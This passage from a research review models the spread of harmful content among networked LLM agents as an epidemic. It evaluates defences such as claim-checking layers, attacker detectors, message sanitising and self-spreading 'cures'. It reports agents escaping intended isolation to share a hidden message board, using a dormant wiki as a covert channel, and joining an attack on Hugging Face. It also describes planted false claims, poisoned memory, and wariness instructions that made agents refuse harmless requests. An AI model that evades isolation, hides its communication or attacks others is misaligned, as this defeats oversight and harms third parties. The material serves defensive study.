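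If 10,000 agents each checked the site every 30 minutes and read the 20 newest posts, about 220 of them would see each post, without needing to follow its author. At the rate Li reports for the end of January, about 43,000 posts a day or 30 a minute, a post would stay among the newest 20 for 40 seconds. The number 20 is a guess, but such a short window is consistent with the fast replies in Zhang and colleagues' sample, where the median first comment came after 16 seconds.

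This is closer to random mixing than to a fixed network, and it limits each post's audience. If the number of posts doubled while the number of readers stayed the same, each post would have half as many readers. A hostile agent could still reach more readers by posting more often, regardless of how many followers it had.

Comments are better evidence of contact than follower links, because an agent has presumably read what it answers. These comments are rarely reciprocated. Of the 148,273 pairs of agents that interacted in Zhang and colleagues' nine-day sample, only 4.1% did so in both directions. Feng and colleagues found 2.9% over a month and Zerhoudi and colleagues 3.3% over 40 days, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. In addition, 91.4% of agents that wrote posts never returned to their own threads. A hostile reply often can't provoke the agent it attacks, because that agent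 never sees it. This would limit the spread on Moltbook of content that depends on two agents provoking each other, but not of content that works on a single reading.

A graph built from comments still misses every agent that read a post without replying, even though what those agents read may influence their later posts. The definition of exposure on Chirper.ai has the same problem, because an agent could read ten toxic posts, leave a toxic comment on a civil one, and be counted as spontaneously toxic. Only a log of what each agent loaded into its context would capture this missing exposure.

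Agents have also communicated through channels that nobody designed for them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to share a message board. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German wiki as a message board for roughly two months, and that independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by agents there. These incidents prompted Wu and colleagues to model rogue sessions. They point out that meeting on the same board does not show how the agents found it. One agent may have told another, they may have had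 the same inputs, or they may have discovered it independently.

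## Which defences do the models suggest, and do they work?

Several defences suggested by the epidemic models sharply reduced harmful content in tests with agents that run on real language models. The most effective ones stop harmful text before other agents read or store it. The tests provide much less evidence about whether the epidemic models' numbers are right, because researchers rarely calculated in advance how much a defence should help.

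### Four ways to lower R0

With random mixing, R0 is contacts per round × p / γ, so an operator can lower it by giving agents fewer contacts, reducing p or raising γ. Protecting some agents also works, because contacts with them don't spread the content. In the earlier example with 1,000 agents, R0 was 2, and halving the contacts, halving p, doubling γ or protecting half the agents would each lower it to 1.

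| Option | Examples | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer contacts | Separate networks for separate tasks | Data transfers without language models |
| Lower adoption per exposure | Checking claims, cleaning memory, safety instructions | Live agents |
| Faster recovery | Repairing infected agents, spreading a protective message | Live agents |
| Protecting chosen agents | Screening the most-read agents | Mostly mathematical simulations |

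Jenkins, in *Critical Mass*, likewise proposes defences modelled on vaccination, using a reproduction number for compromised agents, and supports the theory with simulations.

Wu and colleagues recommend closing unintended links. They did this by switching off a container's networking, and local commands in that container still ran. Harbor, a tool for testing agents, gives each project its own network, and a direct read from one project to another failed. These tests show that isolation blocks a path, but they don't measure how much it would shrink an outbreak. Isolation also suits only agents that don't need to compare answers.

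### How many agents need protection?

Suppose an operator protects a fraction v of the agents, chosen at random, so well that they never catch the content or pass it on. Only a fraction 1 − v of an infected agent's contacts can then succeed, so it infects R0 × (1 − v) others. This is below 1 if

v > 1 − 1/R0

In the file-sharing communities of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the early R ranged from 1.3 with GPT-5.6 Luna to 2.1 with Kimi-K2.6. If a randomly mixing population had these values of R0, an operator would need to protect 23% of agents at the lower value and 52% at the higher.

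Real protection rarely blocks every infection. If it blocks 80%, the second figure rises from 52% to 65% (0.52/0.8). If it blocks half, R is still 1.05 even when every agent is protected.

The threshold also becomes impractical when infections last long. In the *AgentWorm* projection, each infected agent running the least susceptible model caused two new infections per cycle for 20 cycles, so R0 was 40 and the operator would have to protect 97.5% of agents. If the operator cleared half the infections each cycle instead of 5%, R0 would be 4 and the threshold would fall to 75%.

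Protection below the threshold still helps. *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions Reshape Network Immunization Outcomes* (2026) argues that comparisons of protection schemes should include coverage far below the threshold, because final outbreak size can differ greatly there. In the SIR model with an R0 of 2.1, about 82% of agents eventually become infected if none are protected. Protecting 30% of agents reduces the infected share among the unprotected agents to 56%.

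### Why screen the most-read agents first?

Protecting agents at random wastes effort when a few agents do most of the spreading. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the top fifth of the agents infected by step 30 caused 62% of that group's transmissions.

Suppose R is 2.1 and transmission is equally uneven. Protecting a random fifth of the agents lowers R to 2.1 × 0.8, or 1.7. Suppose the operator instead protects the fifth that transmit the most. The remaining agents account for 38% of transmission, so each would infect an average of 0.38 × 2.1/0.8 = 1.0 others if no one were protected. Protection blocks a fifth of those infections, so R falls to 0.8 and the outbreak can't keep growing.

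This is a best case, because it identifies the top spreaders in hindsight. An operator would have to choose agents by their number of readers. That would have identified the three largest spreaders in those runs, but an agent with many readers may never become infected.

A simulation in *EpidemIQs* (2025), a paper on automating epidemic research with language models, shows a similar advantage for targeted protection. Protecting a random half of the nodes left a significant SIR outbreak. Protecting only the nodes with ten links partly suppressed it, although these made up 10.6% of the total, slightly less than the 11.25% the theory required. However, *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) notes that protection can remain local and leave remote groups vulnerable, as might happen if a company screened the busiest agents in only one department.

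Experiments with live agents confirm that hubs matter. Xie and colleagues planted a false claim in two star-shaped systems. The claim infected every agent in both systems when it started at the hub, but the infection rate was 10% in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI when it started at an outer agent.

### Checking claims between agents

Xie and colleagues also built a layer that checks messages on their way between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from the record and sends contradictory ones back to the agent that wrote them, with the evidence and a request to rewrite.

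For the remaining claims, which the record neither supports nor contradicts, the light setting passes them on with a warning label, the middle setting checks only those from hubs, and the strict setting checks them all. In the epidemic model, blocking a claim lowers p and getting it corrected raises γ, but neither changes the communication graph.

The researchers tested the layer on MetaGPT (a chain), AutoGen (fully connected) and LangGraph (a star). They planted false claims either with no framing or presented as company policy or a security emergency. In the table, resource use is averaged over runs that produced a usable, uninfected result. Tokens are the word fragments that a model processes.

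| Defence | Final infection prevented | Usable, uninfected result | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents check their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| AGrail, which screens whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Guard on message routes | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |
| Tracking layer, light | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Tracking layer, middle | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Tracking layer, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

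AGrail and the route guard often prevented infection only by stopping the agents from finishing their work. The tracking layer mostly avoided this, but it was slower and used more tokens.

The paper's headline figure is that the layer prevents final infection in at least 89% of runs, which is the average for the light setting. Bare claims make up a third of that average, and they seldom survive even without a defence. For the two disguised forms alone, the average is 86% in the light setting, 90% in the middle setting and 93% in the strict setting.

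The weakest result was 58%, for the light setting on LangGraph when the claim appeared as company policy. Checking uncertain claims from the hub raised this to 86%, while checking every uncertain claim gave 85%. These results are the most direct evidence from live agents for screening hubs first, although they come from one system and one type of attack.

Detecting false claims barely helped unless the defence layer also acted on them. When the researchers removed its ability to block messages or send them back, it prevented infection in only 3% of runs, compared with 2% without any defence. It still used about 35,000 tokens per run, nearly five times as many as the undefended system.

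### Treating infected agents as well as attackers

Removing the agent that started an outbreak may not stop it if other agents already repeat its message. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a detector to recognise both attackers and the agents they have infected. It tracks how each agent's messages change between rounds and what its neighbours write. The system then replaces suspected attackers with copies of an agent that appears healthy, and edits the replies of infected agents. Replacing an attacker removes a source of new infections, and editing replies has an effect like raising the recovery rate.

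In a preliminary test, the researchers treated the attackers but not the infected agents. After three rounds, harmful behaviour was 11% higher in memory attacks and 30% higher in tool attacks than when they treated both groups. The table shows the share of GPT-4o mini agents that behaved harmfully or gave wrong answers after three rounds with the full system.

| Attack | No defence | Best of six alternatives | INFA-Guard |
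|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading common-sense answers | 59% | 27% | 23% |
| Misleading general-knowledge answers | 41% | 18% | 15% |
| Misleading maths answers | 18% | 7% | 7% |
| Harmful use of tools | 68% | 12% | 2% |
| Poisoned memory | 38% | 18% | 6% |

INFA-Guard's gains over the best alternative were large for tools and memory but small for questions. Some of the remaining wrong answers may be ordinary mistakes, which no defence against contagion would remove. With Qwen3-235B, INFA-Guard was again the best or joint best in four of five tests, but another defence, AgentSafe, did better against tool attacks (0.3% versus 3.7%).

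The detector also worked in larger groups without retraining. It lowered the harmful share after three rounds from 21% to 9% among 20 agents and from 17% to 9% among 50. With it, the agents read 7.2% more tokens and wrote 9.3% more. But it needs labelled examples for training, and it can't stop the first infections because it must observe at least one round of conversation before acting.

### Clean the messages or the summary?

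A summary can look polite and still make the next agent hostile, so checking it for toxic words may come too late. Wang and colleagues compared cleaning the finished summary with cleaning the messages before the model summarised them. They used the same Reddit threads and GPT-4o mini agents as before. The hidden gap is the extra toxicity of the next reply when the summary scores as clean.

| What they cleaned | Average rise in toxicity | Hidden gap |
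|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.168 | 0.140 |
| Finished summary, by rewriting it | 0.024 | 0.086 |
| Finished summary, by blocking flagged updates | 0.041 | 0.103 |
| Messages, by removing toxic text | 0.003 | 0.0004 |
| Messages, by rewriting toxic text | 0.007 | 0.0006 |

Cleaning the messages was clearly better than cleaning the summary, but timing may not be the only reason. Cleaning the messages also made the previous message safe for the next agent to read, while cleaning the summary left that message hostile. It is unclear why cleaning the summary had such a large effect on the average, since the cleaner had a cutoff of 0.5 and no summary had scored that high in the uncleaned runs.

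The advice to clean text before storing it still seems sound, since cleaning removes both routes. Filtering each agent's output was less effective. On Llama 3.1 8B, an output filter cut the average rise from 0.130 to 0.061 but barely changed the hidden gap, which fell from 0.015 to 0.014.

### Spreading a cure

*Cowpox* uses a protective image that spreads between agents by itself, so it suits an operator who controls only a few agents and can't clean every agent's memory. The defence targets the self-copying image from *Agent Smith*, which spreads because agents retrieve it from memory more readily than other images. When one of the operator's agents notices a harmful reply, it creates a harmless image that the memory search ranks even higher. Other agents then retrieve the harmless image instead and pass it on in their chats.

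Let ε be the chance that an agent with the cure converts an infected partner, and η the chance that an infected agent converts a cured one. Once every agent carries one image or the other, the infected share x changes each round by about

−(ε − η) × x × (1 − x)/2

The infection dies out if ε is greater than η. With ε = 0.6, η = 0.2 and half the agents infected, the infected share would fall by five percentage points per round.

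The researchers tested this with 128 live agents, four of which could make the cure. Infection peaked at 55–78% of agents, depending on the attack, and fell to 0–3% by round 50, compared with 94–99% without the cure. But the cure arrived too late to prevent most agents from being infected, since 84–92% had been infected at least once by round 32. When 16 agents could make the cure, infection peaked lower, at close to 40%.

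*Cowpox* acknowledges that conversations may become monotonous as the same few cures spread. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) makes this its main criticism, arguing that the cure suppresses the infection by replacing one dominant image with another, so agents don't return to normal. By round 64, the variety of images that agents retrieved was 41–60% of the healthy level with *Cowpox*, compared with 27–29% when the attack was undefended.

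The criticism is partly right. Agents did choose from a narrower range of images, and their subject matter moved away from normal. But the subject matter did not become uniform, since another of the paper's measures, how widely the meanings of their conversations varied, stayed close to the healthy level.

Ma and colleagues instead have each agent look for the infection in its own memory. Before a real chat, the agent simulates conversations between several invented characters. If the characters keep retrieving the same image and their conversations are all alike, the agent probably carries a harmful image. If its behaviour has just changed suddenly, the agent deletes its newest image. Otherwise, it repeatedly splits its image collection in half to find the harmful one.

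At most 5.5% of agents ever became infected with this method, compared with 95–100% under *Cowpox* in the same tests. The variety of images stayed at the healthy level on the main model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, but fell to 54% of that level on InternVL2-8B. The method also took about twice as long and wrongly flagged 6–7% of healthy agents. In a separate test, it deleted about a fifth of the harmless images in the collections it cleaned.

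The comparison favours local cleaning because every agent has to run it, while *Cowpox* is meant for operators who control only a few agents. The infection figures reported for two other models, InternVL2 and InstructBLIP, are identical to each other, both for *Cowpox* and for the undefended attack, which suggests an error in at least one set.

### The cost to cooperation

A suspicious agent may reject useful requests along with harmful ones. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, which used OpenAI models from 2024. They gave one agent a harmful instruction and checked whether the group eventually carried it out. Separately, they asked agents to do unusual but harmless things.

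Two of the defences were instructions to be wary. The other two were "vaccines", false memories in which the agent had already received a harmful request and refused it. One of the instructions and one of the vaccines also encouraged agents to warn their colleagues.

| Defence | Runs without the harmful outcome | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| Instruction to be wary | 87% | 52% |
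| Instruction to be wary and warn others | 88% | 61% |
| False memory of refusing | 83% | 88% |
| False memory of refusing and warning others | 90% | 88% |

The plain instruction cut harmful outcomes by 45% and acceptance of harmless requests by 40%, so it did little to help agents tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The memory of refusing and warning others cut harmful outcomes by 57% without reducing cooperation. The plain false memory may not have helped, since its gain of about seven points could be due to chance.

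The averages combine very different results from individual models. Instructions to be wary made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe, lowering its success rate from 86% to 67–72%. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o avoided the harmful outcome in every run with either instruction, but accepted only 17–26% of harmless requests, down from 92%.

Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation, and some caution about such requests would be sensible in a real laboratory. Still, if the study had counted only harmful outcomes, the instructions and the vaccines would have looked about equally good.

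### Did the models predict the improvement?

None of these studies' main results compare a defence's effect with a reduction calculated beforehand from an epidemic model. Xie and colleagues' infection curves flattened earlier with the tracking layer, as they should if p falls or γ rises, but fitting new values of p or γ to those curves would only describe the improvement after the fact. The *Cowpox* equations imply that the infection eventually disappears, and it nearly did, but the paper does not derive how long this should take.

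Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough check of the common assumption that the effects of separate defences multiply. On Llama, 24% of the average rise in toxicity remained after cleaning the transcript, 62% after cleaning memory, and 46% after fine-tuning the model to prefer civil replies. If these effects were independent, all three defences together would leave 0.24 × 0.62 × 0.46 = 7% of the original 0.130, or about 0.009. The measured rise was 0.006, with a standard error of 0.003, which fits the assumption well. However, this checks the assumption only for average toxicity in short chains, not for R0.

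A direct test would measure p between isolated pairs of agents with and without a defence, use the two values to predict spread in a network, and then run the network to check the prediction. For example, if each infected agent exposes four others and a defence cuts p from 0.4 to 0.2, R0 should fall from 1.6 to 0.8. Outbreaks that could have grown without the defence should then end after about five infections on average, including the first.
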